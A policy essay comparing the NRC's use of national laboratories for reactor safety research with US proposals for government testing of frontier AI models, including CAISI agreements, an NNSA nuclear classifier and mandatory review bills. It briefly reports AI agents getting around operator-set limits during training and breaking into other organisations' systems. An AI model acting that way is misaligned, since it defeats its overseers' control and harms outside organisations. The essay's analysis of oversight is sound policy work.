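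By then they were advising the NRC to leave more of the testing to applicants. That may be the best use of a small budget, but it makes the NRC depend more on the companies for its knowledge, and it works only if the staff know enough to ask for the right tests. In November 2026 the NRC narrowed the Advisory Committee's role, as The Vanguard USA (2026) reported.

### Idaho's offer to help the Energy Department

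In April 2025, Idaho National Laboratory director John Wagner, senior counsel Stephen Burdick and associate director Jess Gehin proposed a different way to approve reactors. Behr (2025) describes their paper, "Recommendations to Improve Nuclear Licensing", in *DOE-led nuclear licensing gains traction under Trump*.

The Idaho officials proposed letting developers of advanced reactors choose a process led by the Energy Department, with the laboratory advising it, instead of the NRC's. The Department already authorises test reactors on its own sites. The officials wanted to extend this to commercial projects on federal land, and suggested that the Department might approve commercial designs for use elsewhere. They also proposed a new law to put small modular reactors under the "minimal" regulation that applies to university reactors, citing the modular reactors' advanced safety features and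 the industry's good record.

Burdick said that a House committee, not the Trump administration, had requested the paper. Before joining the laboratory, he had represented reactor developers as a lawyer. In his experience, the NRC's process involved too many meetings and gave opponents too many chances to challenge a design. He thought the Department's process was somewhat easier for the first reactor of a kind, and hoped that when a company applied for a commercial licence, the NRC would rely on the Department's approval more than it had in the past.

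Licensing may not have held back American reactors as much as this suggests. The NRC received applications for 26 new reactors in the first decade of this century. According to its historian, Thomas Wellock, cheap natural gas, cost overruns at the Vogtle plant in Georgia and the safety reviews after Fukushima all helped cool the expected boom. Faster licensing would have helped with only some of these problems.

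Judi Greenwald, who heads the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that supports advanced reactors, agreed that a company should be able to use a Department authorisation to speed up its licence application. But she wanted the Department and the NRC to work together more closely and not compete. She said that deciding whether a reactor may run commercially for 40 years requires a different evaluation from deciding whether to test it, and that the NRC must make the regulatory decisions.

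### Executive Order 14300 and the reorganisation

On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, "Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission". Some of Idaho's main recommendations appear in that order or in the other nuclear orders he issued that month. The administration wanted new reactors partly to supply electricity to the AI industry.

Trump ordered a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations and guidance, with an 18-month limit on reviewing a new reactor. *Navigating Nuclear* (Campbell 2026) explains that he also told the agency to reconsider two principles of radiation protection: that plants should keep doses as low as they reasonably can, and that harm is proportional to dose even when the dose is very small. Section 5(d) of his order required a faster route for reactor designs that the Energy Department or the military had already tested. According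 to Behr, the NRC would not be allowed to "revisit" risks that those departments had considered.

Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary, and John Deutch, a former director of the CIA, wrote that the orders did not mention the importance of reactor safety and would reduce the NRC's independence. Several former chairs of the NRC worried about the White House budget office's role in rewriting the rules.

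The NRC had already changed its stated purpose. In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, a law meant to speed the deployment of new reactors, and in January 2025 the agency adopted a mission statement under which it protects the public by "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment of civilian nuclear energy technologies". This still differs from the AEC's duty to promote nuclear power, since the NRC has no reactors to develop and no laboratories to supply with work. But a research manager choosing between a test that might delay a design and a review that would help to approve one now has a mission statement that favours the review.

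The reorganisation that the NRC announced in February 2026 left the Office of Research outside the new business lines. According to the NRC's web page on the change, *Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research*, staff will rank research by how much it should contribute to critical licensing and inspection work, and will use related work at the Energy Department's laboratories. The agency's technical training centre and apprenticeship programme will move into the office. Its staff could therefore grow while it does less research, so comparing future staff numbers with the 197 in 2021 could be misleading.

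The NRC's planned cuts fall more heavily on research than on the rest of the agency. It requested 8% less money overall and 196 fewer posts for 2027, while funding for reactor research would fall by 18%.

| | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on operating reactors | $37.6 million, 122 posts | $42.6 million, 99 posts | $36.0 million, 88 posts |
| Research on new reactors | $22.9 million, 63 posts | $19.1 million, 57 posts | $14.7 million, 46 posts |
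| Licensing of new reactors | $33.3 million, 127 posts | $42.8 million, 156 posts | $46.1 million, 161 posts |

The NRC is cutting research on new reactors to free resources for licensing, since it expects to review seven applications to build advanced reactors. The cuts cover computer modelling, microreactors, instruments and controls, cybersecurity, fusion and devices that protect a plant from earthquakes. This is a reasonable way to meet a deadline, but reviewers still need to understand the designs, and research is one of the main ways NRC staff learn about them.

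The agency is also losing people it did not plan to lose. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that those who had left were "the very senior, most experienced folks", and that interns and fellows would replace them, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The NRC requested an extra $1.7 million and seven posts to run its apprenticeship programme every year. Apprentices will help in time, but they cannot yet judge whether a laboratory has chosen the right method.

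### Reusing evidence from demonstration reactors

The NRC proposed a rule to carry out section 5(d) in April 2026 and announced the final version on 22 October. It was the first major change to the reactor regulations finished under the order. A company that has tested a reactor in an Energy Department or military programme may now use the analyses, test data and other information from that programme in its application for a commercial licence. The military route could soon become important, because in August the Army awarded up to $2.2 billion to five companies to build and run microreactors at its bases, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*.

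The applicant must still show that the plant meets the NRC's requirements. It must also identify every difference in design, site or hazards between the demonstration reactor and the commercial one that could affect safety.

Suppose a company runs a small helium-cooled reactor at Idaho for two years with the Department's authorisation, and then wants to build a larger one near a town. Fuel temperatures measured at Idaho would be valuable to the NRC, because data from a whole working reactor are much better than the small-scale tests and calculations it has often had to rely on. But the fuel in the larger reactor may run hotter, two years is too short to learn much about how graphite and steel will age over 40, and the new site has its own earthquake risk and nearby population. The applicant lists the differences, and an NRC reviewer has to notice any that are missing.

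The NRC followed the rule with voluntary guidance, effective 23 November 2026, that explains to applicants how the earlier evidence relates to NRC requirements. According to the National Law Review's *The NRC Seeks Public Comment by May 18 on Interim Guidance* (2026), the April draft was meant to keep technical staff in several agencies from reviewing the same material. The draft would let NRC staff "adjust the focus and depth" of their review where the Department or the military had already examined a feature. It also encouraged companies to consider the NRC's needs before or during the demonstration.

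The agency received 136 comments on the rule. Supporters, including the Heritage Foundation and the reactor companies Valar Atomics and Deep Fission, called the usual route slow and expensive. Sceptics included the Union of Concerned Scientists and state agencies from Oregon and New York. Commenters feared that secrecy might keep some military or Department data from public view, and noted that the military and the Department may accept different levels of risk and different containment arrangements.

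Common Dreams' *Are Trump’s nuclear plans illegal?* describes harsher comments from thirteen groups. They called the proposal the "Rubber-Stamp Rule" and argued that it broke the laws that separated the regulator from the promoter. In their view, a company could simply submit the Department's approval as proof that its reactor was safe. Tim Judson of the Nuclear Information and Resource Service added that the military routinely exposes its own people to dangers that the law protects civilians from.

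In reply, the NRC added a subsection confirming that its safety standards had not changed. It said that nothing in the rule "allows the NRC to forego an independent review" or hands its decisions to another agency. The text of the final rule supports the NRC's argument, because an earlier approval does not excuse an applicant from any requirement. Judson's point about the military is harder to address through the rule's wording. A design can meet the Army's standard for soldiers but fail the NRC's standard for a town's residents, and only a fairly deep review would reveal the problem.

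The depth of the review therefore matters, and several pressures favor a shallower one. Trump's order tells the NRC not to revisit issues that have already been reviewed, the draft guidance lets staff examine those issues less closely, and the budget request would leave fewer researchers to examine them. A reviewer with 18 months and a stack of Department analyses could read them critically, repeat the important calculations and ask for more tests, or could just check that there is a document for each requirement. Either would count as an independent review. The first commercial applications to use the rule should show which is happening, if the NRC publishes what its staff recalculated and what they accepted without checking.

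### Whether a contracted laboratory can become a rival reviewer

Idaho National Laboratory cannot license reactors. The Energy Department would issue any authorisation, and under the October rule the NRC still decides on a commercial licence. But the laboratory's engineers could end up doing most of the technical review of a new design, and they would do it for the Energy Department instead of the NRC.

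The NRC controls the questions and the method when it hires a laboratory, but the Department controls them when Idaho's engineers help it to authorise a test reactor. A company may then include the engineers' conclusions in its application to the NRC. The same engineers may do both jobs, and just as honestly, but the NRC would not have chosen what they examined for the Department. Regulators made the same complaint about Milton Shaw's division in 1971.

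The arrangement would also leave the NRC with fewer experts to hire. Congress's 2005 exception to the conflict rules might let the agency hire engineers to review a design they had helped to authorise, but their advice would be worth less. Other laboratories could sometimes do the review instead, though for unusual coolants and fuels there may be only one or two suitable groups. With about $22 million a year for all its research contracts, the NRC is not well placed to keep one of those groups free of authorisation work.

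Developers would be able to choose who reviews their first reactor, and the Idaho officials wrote that companies already see the Department's process as much shorter and simpler. That may be partly because the Department's review covers only one reactor on a remote government site. If companies came to treat that approval as covering a fleet, the NRC would have to defend every additional question against complaints that it was causing delay.

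Section 205 of the 1974 Act gives the NRC one way to avoid this, by letting it ask the Department for research and for access to its facilities. Before a demonstration reactor starts up, NRC staff could ask for extra thermometers in the core, or for a test in which the operators deliberately shut off the cooling, and write down what they expect to happen. The result would then be partly the NRC's own evidence, at a small fraction of the cost of the old Idaho test reactor. But the NRC would have to pay for the additions, and it would need people who know which measurements to ask for. Its 2027 budget request would cut the research on microreactors and computer modelling that would teach them this.

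## What national laboratories do for AI safety and what has been proposed

The Energy Department's laboratories also test AI models, but no federal agency licenses frontier models, so the laboratories have no customer like the NRC for this work. Several agencies test the models themselves or have laboratories do it, mostly with the developers' consent, and the developer usually decides what to do about the results.

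### CAISI's agreements with developers

The government's main tester of frontier models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the US AI Safety Institute and is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. President Trump has told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

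CAISI has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models for national security risks before release. It had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, when it signed the last three agreements, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The developers also supply versions with weaker safeguards. Testers need these because a model that refuses to help with an attack may still be able to help, and users sometimes find ways around refusals. CAISI can also test models in classified facilities, where its staff can use secret information to write questions and judge the answers.

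CAISI had about $10 million a year in mid-2025, roughly a tenth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. CAISI's budget was less than half of what the NRC sought for research contracts in its 2027 budget request. In *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), lawyers at WilmerHale say they expect the next Congress to ask how recent changes in CAISI's leadership and staff have affected its capacity and independence.

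The agreements are voluntary, and CAISI does not license models. If it finds that a model can help someone break into a power company's network, it can tell the developer but can't order a fix or a delay.

CAISI's guidance is voluntary too. In October 2026 CAISI, the National Security Agency and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency published ten practices for incidents during training and testing in which AI agents, without instruction, get around the limits their operators have set. The agencies recommend that developers watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm that they have contained the agents before letting them resume work, and notify the government.

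### Tests that need weapons scientists

Judging whether a model's advice on building a nuclear weapon would work requires knowledge of how such weapons function, much of which is secret. A developer's staff mostly can't make that judgement, but scientists at the Department of Energy's weapons laboratories can. According to the department's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the department develops adversarial tests, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful behaviour out of a model. It concentrates on nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological threats, and on cyberattacks against the power grid.

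In November 2024 the AI Safety Institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce to coordinate this kind of work. The taskforce included the Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and Health departments, and ten national laboratories through the Energy Department. The institute led the taskforce but could not order a developer to submit a model or change one.

The best-known nuclear case began with an agreement between Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the nuclear weapons agency that oversees Sandia. From April 2024, NNSA specialists tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could give dangerous help with nuclear weapons. The two then worked with the national laboratories on a *classifier*, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless ones.

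The NNSA could not give Anthropic its classified knowledge, and Anthropic wanted to keep its users' conversations private, so the NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that it could share. Anthropic used the list to make up test conversations. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that the classifier had sorted these conversations with 96% accuracy in preliminary tests, and that the company had begun using it on real ones.

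This is a good example of a laboratory's knowledge changing a product, and it took less than a year and a half. It is weaker evidence about how well the safeguard works, because the company that sells the model reported the result, the test conversations were artificial, and outsiders cannot check whether the warning signs are the right ones. Much of the evidence about weapons will also have to stay secret, whoever commissions it, unlike most NRC research findings.

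Biological tests have involved less secrecy. In July 2024 OpenAI and Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, announced a plan to measure how much GPT-4o could help people with ordinary laboratory tasks such as growing and separating cells. They planned to include both trained scientists and novices, because helping an expert work faster presents a different risk from enabling a beginner to do something new.

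### Testing AI for the power grid

The Energy Department's cybersecurity office worked with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California to build the Mjölnir AI Testbed for the companies that run the electricity system. FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* describes the platform. Utilities, grid operators, equipment vendors and researchers can upload a model and attack it. The testbed measures how easily the attacks manipulate the model or make it leak information, so a utility could compare two products before buying one.

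Mjölnir tests whether an attacker could turn a company's AI against the company, not whether a frontier model could help someone design a weapon or escape its developer's control. The person who uploads the model gets the result and decides what to do with it.

Sandia's related project, Scaled Testing for AI Systems, evaluates AI in simulations of critical energy infrastructure. The cybersecurity office runs it alongside work on making AI more useful, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Advances AI Cybersecurity for Critical Infrastructure*. In another of the office's projects, Sandia is developing a system that uses AI to find cyber threats to energy equipment. The department reported in September 2026 that this system detected and located threats with 95% accuracy and cut data preparation time from about two months to a few hours.

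The NRC would class the first project as closer to confirmatory research and the second as development, but the same office pays for both. The office wants safe, useful AI in the energy system, so it has some reason to want honest tests. But the tests mainly serve organisations that want to adopt AI, and the office has no say over whether a developer releases a frontier model.

### Executive Order 14409

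On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI and security. A White House official said that the testing framework it called for was complete by the deadline and that talks on the next steps had begun (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*).

The framework covers only cyber capabilities. A small group of national security officials sets classified benchmarks, and the director of the NSA decides which models do well enough on them to count as "covered frontier models". The government then asks the developer for access to such a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to "trusted partners", which get it before the general public and may include companies that run critical infrastructure.

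Keeping the benchmarks secret prevents developers from training models on the questions and foreign governments from learning which attacks worry the NSA. However, outsiders can't tell whether the tests measure the right things. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes, and that the government has published no criteria for choosing trusted partners.

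The order gives the government no power to require a licence or approval for a new model, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. But the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation claims in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. If that is right, developers already face a kind of licensing without published standards or a formal way to challenge a decision.

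| Activity | Who commissions it | Who pays | What the testers look for | Who acts on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's evaluations | CAISI, by agreement with each developer | Commerce Department | National security risks | The developer |
| Nuclear tests of Claude | Anthropic and the NNSA | Not announced | Help with nuclear weapons | Anthropic |
| Mjölnir | Energy Department | Energy Department | Weak points in AI for the energy system | Whoever uploads the model |
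| Benchmarks under Order 14409 | National security agencies | Federal government | Ability to carry out cyberattacks | The NSA decides which models qualify; the developer decides whether to give access |

### The Genesis Mission

The Energy Department is also trying to speed up the development and use of AI. Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 and put the department in charge. The mission is meant to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in one system that researchers can use to make discoveries faster. The department wants to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

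The department cannot do this without the companies that make the chips and the models. In December 2025 it announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. All five companies whose models CAISI tests are therefore partners in the department's main AI programme. The department also plans to let private developers build AI data centres and power plants on its land, at sites it chose in 2025, including Idaho and Oak Ridge.

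ExecutiveGov reports that NIST, CAISI's parent agency, also joined the Genesis Mission in August 2026, when it signed a memorandum of understanding with the Energy Department's Office of Science to advance AI work under the programme. This could help CAISI get computing time and expertise that it can't afford. It also means that the agency responsible for testing frontier models has agreed to help the department that promotes them.

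Scientists at a laboratory that uses a company's model every day will learn things about it that a visiting tester might miss. They will have good reason to report faults that spoil their work, but less reason to report that a useful model is too dangerous to release. The Energy Department wants the programme to succeed and needs continued access to the models, though it does not own them.

### Proposals that put the Energy Department in charge

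In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would create an evaluation programme inside the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over material such as a model's code, training data and *weights* (the numbers that determine how it behaves). A developer that released a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

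The department would test for dangers such as loss of control and use by hostile governments, and would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within about a year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill sets no passing score, so a developer could meet its duties by taking part and then release a model that did badly in the tests. But the department could get information that CAISI now receives only if a developer agrees.

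In *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), the economist Samuel Hammond proposed that the US government compel the leading AI developers to work together under officials from the Energy Department or a civilian agency such as NIST. The developers would disclose their plans in confidence, agree on safety rules and do joint safety research. The government would build highly secure data centres with no connection to outside networks.

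Hammond suggested sorting research into three tiers. Most commercial work would be green, and companies could continue it freely. Developers of models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4 would be in the orange tier and have to accept safety tests and outside audits and keep their weights private. The riskiest training would be red, and companies could do it only in government data centres. Outside researchers would also get access to large models, which few of them could otherwise afford to study.

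Hammond thought "several billion dollars" would let the government train models more powerful than companies could justify commercially. The aim was to see dangerous behaviour years early and under controlled conditions. He accepted that the project might create the danger it was meant to study, but he thought companies would build such systems anyway, so it would be better to encounter the first dangerous one in a secure facility.

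His cost estimate is out of date. The Federation of American Scientists cites xAI's Colossus cluster, which has 200,000 specialised chips, as an example of a company's computing power. At about $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost $6 billion. The government has never adopted his plan. The Genesis Mission has some of the same elements, including government computers and partnerships with the leading developers, but its main purpose is scientific discovery.

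### A hazard scale and resident examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned document from November 2026, proposes that NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies jointly define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. These organisations would check the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

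Federal examiners would then work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to models and buildings, and would review safeguards during development. Companies that supply AI for high-risk military and intelligence work would have to disclose known risks, and could face civil penalties for hiding them.

The document cites the Energy Department's nuclear hazard categories and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's biosafety levels for laboratories. It also cites federal oversight of nuclear plants, where the NRC stations its own inspectors. But the Energy Department's categories apply to its own nuclear facilities, whose safety it mostly regulates itself. The framework therefore combines a scale used for self-regulation with examiners like those of an outside regulator.

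The framework has no legal force and includes no cost estimate. It also has no research programme comparable to the NRC's, although examiners would sometimes need experiments to decide whether a safeguard worked. The laboratories could presumably run those experiments, but the framework gives them a role only in setting the levels.

ARI's blueprint also relies on government examiners, and copies the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest banks. It would cover developers that spend at least $100 million a year on training and have used at least 10²⁶ operations on one model. One group of officials would test models and another would inspect the developer's safety practices. The two checks complement each other because a developer may test a model properly and then ignore the result.

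ARI suggests a single body could do all of this under the special hiring and pay rules of a national laboratory. Private firms might take over some inspections later, but the government would always do some itself so that it could check their work. The government could also halt dangerous work for 72 hours, but would have to ask a court for more time. The scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. ARI published the blueprint as advice to lawmakers, and Congress has not adopted it.

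### Assessors outside the Energy Department

Liu's October 2026 proposal would keep most of Order 14409 but add an independent assessor between the developer and the agencies. The Defense Department would name federally funded research centres to do the work. Liu suggests centres run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University, which already have secure buildings, cleared staff and contracts with the department. An assessor would examine a model and report, and the agencies would make the final decision, much as they do when they approve cloud computing services for government use.

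She argues that these centres would have no stake in the outcome, because their agreements restrict outside work and they do not rely on money from developers. The NRC's waste analysis centre in San Antonio is a partial precedent. However, the Defense Department is also a customer for commercial AI, so its centres would be independent of the developers but would still depend on an agency that wants to use the models.

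Liu accepts that the extra step would take time and money but gives no total cost. She also wants NIST to publish the qualifications for trusted partners. At the start of December 2026, the proposal was less than two months old and the government had not announced that it would adopt it.

The Federation of American Scientists' earlier plan, from 2025, was to enlarge CAISI itself into "CAISI+", which would test frontier models, warn the president about severe AI threats and pay for research on reliability and control. CAISI+ would have 80 to 150 technical staff. It would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run, or about 7 to 15 times CAISI's budget at the time.

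Much of the plan concerns secure computing. Some tests require a model's full weights, so the testers would have to keep a copy, which foreign spies would want to steal. The plan cites an estimate that the testers would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train Llama 3.1. But the site would have to withstand attacks by the most capable governments, which the plan says no existing data centre can do. CAISI would use the Energy Department's classified computers until its own were ready, and would keep using the laboratories' machines for less sensitive work.

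Like the NRC's Office of Research, CAISI+ would borrow some equipment from the laboratories, but it would also have its own facility. The plan calls for CAISI+ to be fully working by early 2027. CAISI has since changed its name, but there is no sign that it has grown on that scale.

### Mandatory review and the new Congress

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. It would end the voluntary approach by requiring developers to give the NSA access to covered models before releasing them or substantially changing any already in use. The NSA would review the models for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

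The NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could extend the review by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. This protects companies from indefinite delays, but it also means an understaffed agency could lose its power over a model by being slow. MeriTalk reports that Gottheimer thinks private testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

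| Proposal | Who would do the testing | Power over a release | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | Energy Department | Developers must take part first | None |
| Hammond's project (2023) | Government and developers together | Riskiest training only in government facilities | Several billion dollars |
| Safety and security framework (2026) | Federal examiners inside companies | Required safeguards at each hazard level | None |
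| ARI's blueprint | Government examiners, with private firms later | Binding standards and emergency orders | None |
| Liu's assessors (2026) | Defense Department research centres | Agencies decide, as under Order 14409 | None |
| CAISI+ (2025) | An enlarged CAISI | To be studied | $67–155 million a year, plus setup |
| Gottheimer–Lawler bill (2026) | NSA | Release generally depends on the NSA's recommendations | None |

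Congress had enacted none of these by the start of December 2026. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

The next Congress will probably be more interested. Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans, which may be possible because several Republicans, including Hawley, want tighter control of AI. But Trump opposes binding AI rules and could veto a bill. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives (Wiblin, *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*), so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 more votes in the House. Wiblin suggests attaching popular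 measures to bills that Congress has to pass.

In September 2026, Senate negotiators had a draft bill that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework that included a federal role in testing (Roll Call 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*).

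Supporters of testing disagree about who should do it. Gottheimer wants the government to review models itself. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, listed strong requirements for third-party evaluation among his priorities in WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee's Republican chairman, hopes for bipartisan agreement on catastrophic risk but opposes Hickenlooper's plan for a separate AI committee. A national laboratory could test models as part of a government programme or as an outside assessor, but Congress would have to decide who could direct it and who would pay.

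## Whether the nuclear arrangement would work for AI

None of the proposals before Congress copies the whole of the NRC's arrangement, in which a regulator with power over companies pays laboratories it does not own to check what those companies claim. Someone who wanted to copy it for frontier models would have to defend five premises:

1. The public needs evidence about frontier models that their developers did not supply.
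2. The national laboratories have the people, computers and access to models to produce that evidence, or could get them.
3. Some public body has the authority to order the research and act on it.
4. The laboratories' owner has no stake in the outcome.
5. The results arrive in time to matter.

If one of these is false, laboratory testing may still be worth paying for, but it will not do for AI what it does for reactors. The NRC has had trouble with the owner's stake and with slow results, so it would be unfair to hold AI testing to a standard that nuclear regulation never met.

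### Evidence the developers did not supply

Fuel companies had little reason to pay for tests like Argonne's on used cladding, because the results might have cost them money. An AI developer has a similar reason not to look too hard for a fault that would delay a product. Rishi Sunak, who created the UK's AI Security Institute as prime minister, told The Star (*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026) that "companies can't be left to mark their own homework".

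The institute has shown that outsiders can produce useful evidence. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but did not release it to the public, because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in the world's networks. The institute was the only government body outside the US with access. It published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely.

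But Anthropic itself had raised the alarm about Mythos. Developers have also disclosed that their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI now promote independent evaluation firms to vet their companies' safety practices. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asks what role is left for government testers if the largest companies do all this (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, Associated Press in La Nación, November 2026).

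An AI developer can limit what an outside firm sees, and it can stop using the firm. The NRC lets a reactor company do its own analysis and bases the licence on it, but the company cannot decide how much of the plant the NRC may examine. So the public needs evidence whose scope the developer does not control, but a government employee does not have to produce it.

Someone also has to publish the research. CAISI has stopped releasing its research, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why. Findings that CAISI shares only with the developer and the White House may still make a model safer, but they give the public no new evidence.

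### People, computers and access

The strongest reason to use the laboratories is that they have knowledge companies can't legally have. Their weapons scientists can judge whether a model's advice about a nuclear bomb would work, and can do so in buildings designed to protect secrets. Sandia can also test AI in simulated energy infrastructure, which a developer would have little reason to build. The developer is better placed to answer most other questions about a frontier model.

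| What a tester needs | What the laboratories have | What developers control |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Weapons science, infrastructure, handling of secrets | The people who trained the model |
| The model | Any model whose weights are public | Weights of closed models, early versions, versions with weaker safeguards |
| Records | Results of their own tests | Training data, internal incidents, users' conversations |
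| Computers | Large scientific supercomputers | Most of the largest AI clusters |

National laboratories have fewer AI chips than the largest companies, but they appear to have enough for testing. El Capitan, the Lawrence Livermore supercomputer that became the world's fastest in November 2024, has about 44,000 processors that can run AI models. xAI's cluster had 200,000 chips by 2025, and companies have kept building. But the Federation of American Scientists estimated that testing would need 128 to 512 chips, and 512 is only about 1% of El Capitan's total. A public programme would need far more if it had to train its own frontier models, and nobody has settled whether good safety research requires that.

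Even 1% of a machine is expensive to run. If a tester used 512 chips around the clock for the 30 days that the government may ask for under Executive Order 14409, the test would take 368,640 chip-hours and cost about $1.1 million at an assumed $3 an hour. Nine such tests would use up CAISI's annual budget of $10 million. Spending less on each test would make the results misleading, as the UK institute warned in a briefing summarised in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A model that fails to break into a system on a small budget may succeed on a larger one. The laboratories' computers would help, but El Capitan is mainly used to simulate nuclear weapons, and a testing programme would have to compete for time on it.

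Expertise in AI itself may be harder to find. Sayash Kapoor of the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely AI agents act. Testers used to check whether an agent had booked the right flight, but it can do that and still make a serious mistake along the way, so they have to examine every step. The laboratories have no head start in this work. They would have to compete with AI companies for staff, although laboratory contractors can at least pay more than a government office can.

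The national laboratories could hire the people and buy the computing time, but they can't buy access to a closed model unless its developer agrees. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gets that access by agreement, and a laboratory working for CAISI would depend on the same agreement. If the laboratory tests a model through the developer's servers, the weights don't have to be moved, but the developer may be able to see the test questions. Testing on the laboratory's own computers keeps the questions private but requires the laboratory to protect a copy of the weights.

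This premise is therefore partly true. The laboratories could do excellent research on weapons, infrastructure and models with public weights, and could learn to do much of the rest, but developers would still decide which closed models the laboratories could study.

### Authority to order the research and act on it

Because the NRC can refuse a licence, companies have a reason to answer its questions, and laboratories have a reason to think their results will affect its decisions. In *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (The National Interest, 2025), Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic argue that the US should copy the 1954 Atomic Energy Act, which opened nuclear power to private companies under a single federal regulator. They think clear national rules would help American AI companies compete with China's.

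That regulator was the AEC, whose double role Congress ended 20 years later. This counts against giving a single regulator the job of keeping the US ahead, but it does not refute the case for having a single regulator.

No US agency now has the authority over AI that the 1954 Act gave the AEC over reactors. The closest the federal government came was President Biden's 2023 order, which required developers to report plans to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share their safety test results with the government. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the order never required any particular test. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Stanciuc reported that the testing framework under Order 14409 is voluntary. The safety pact that Trump and the leading companies signed in September is also voluntary, and the administration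 has not explained how it will check compliance.

Voluntary testing has already changed a product, which is the best reason to think regulatory authority is unnecessary. Anthropic chose to build a safeguard from warning signs that the government's nuclear weapons specialists wrote. However, this was an easy case, because Anthropic had nothing to gain from helping people build bombs, and the safeguard affects only a few conversations. Voluntary testing is much less likely to work if a laboratory finds a fault in a company's main product a week before launch.

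A regulator also gives researchers questions to answer. The needs of the NRC's own reviewers have driven most of its research, and Argonne's finding about brittle cladding mattered because a rule had already set a limit. AI has few such limits. If a laboratory reports that a model completes 30% of a set of simulated attacks, no law sets how many is too many. In Britain, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, similarly put defining the harms and the acceptable risks first among ten gaps.

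The premise is currently false. The Gottheimer–Lawler bill would make it partly true for cyberattacks and weapons, but the NSA would set the limits.

### The stake of the laboratories' owner

The Department of Energy does not sell AI models, and some laboratory researchers have a good record of contradicting their funders. Oak Ridge's scientists criticised the AEC's cooling criteria at a public hearing, at some risk to their careers. But the department says its Genesis Mission aims to "secure technological leadership in the age of artificial intelligence", and the department depends on the leading developers to achieve that. All five companies whose models CAISI tests are partners in the mission.

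A defender of the laboratories could reply that the NRC used them for decades even though their owner wanted nuclear power to succeed. The NRC distinguished that general wish from a specific stake, such as a licence application. Whether AI partnerships are closer to a general wish or a specific stake depends on their details, and section 170A of the Atomic Energy Act provides a way to examine them.

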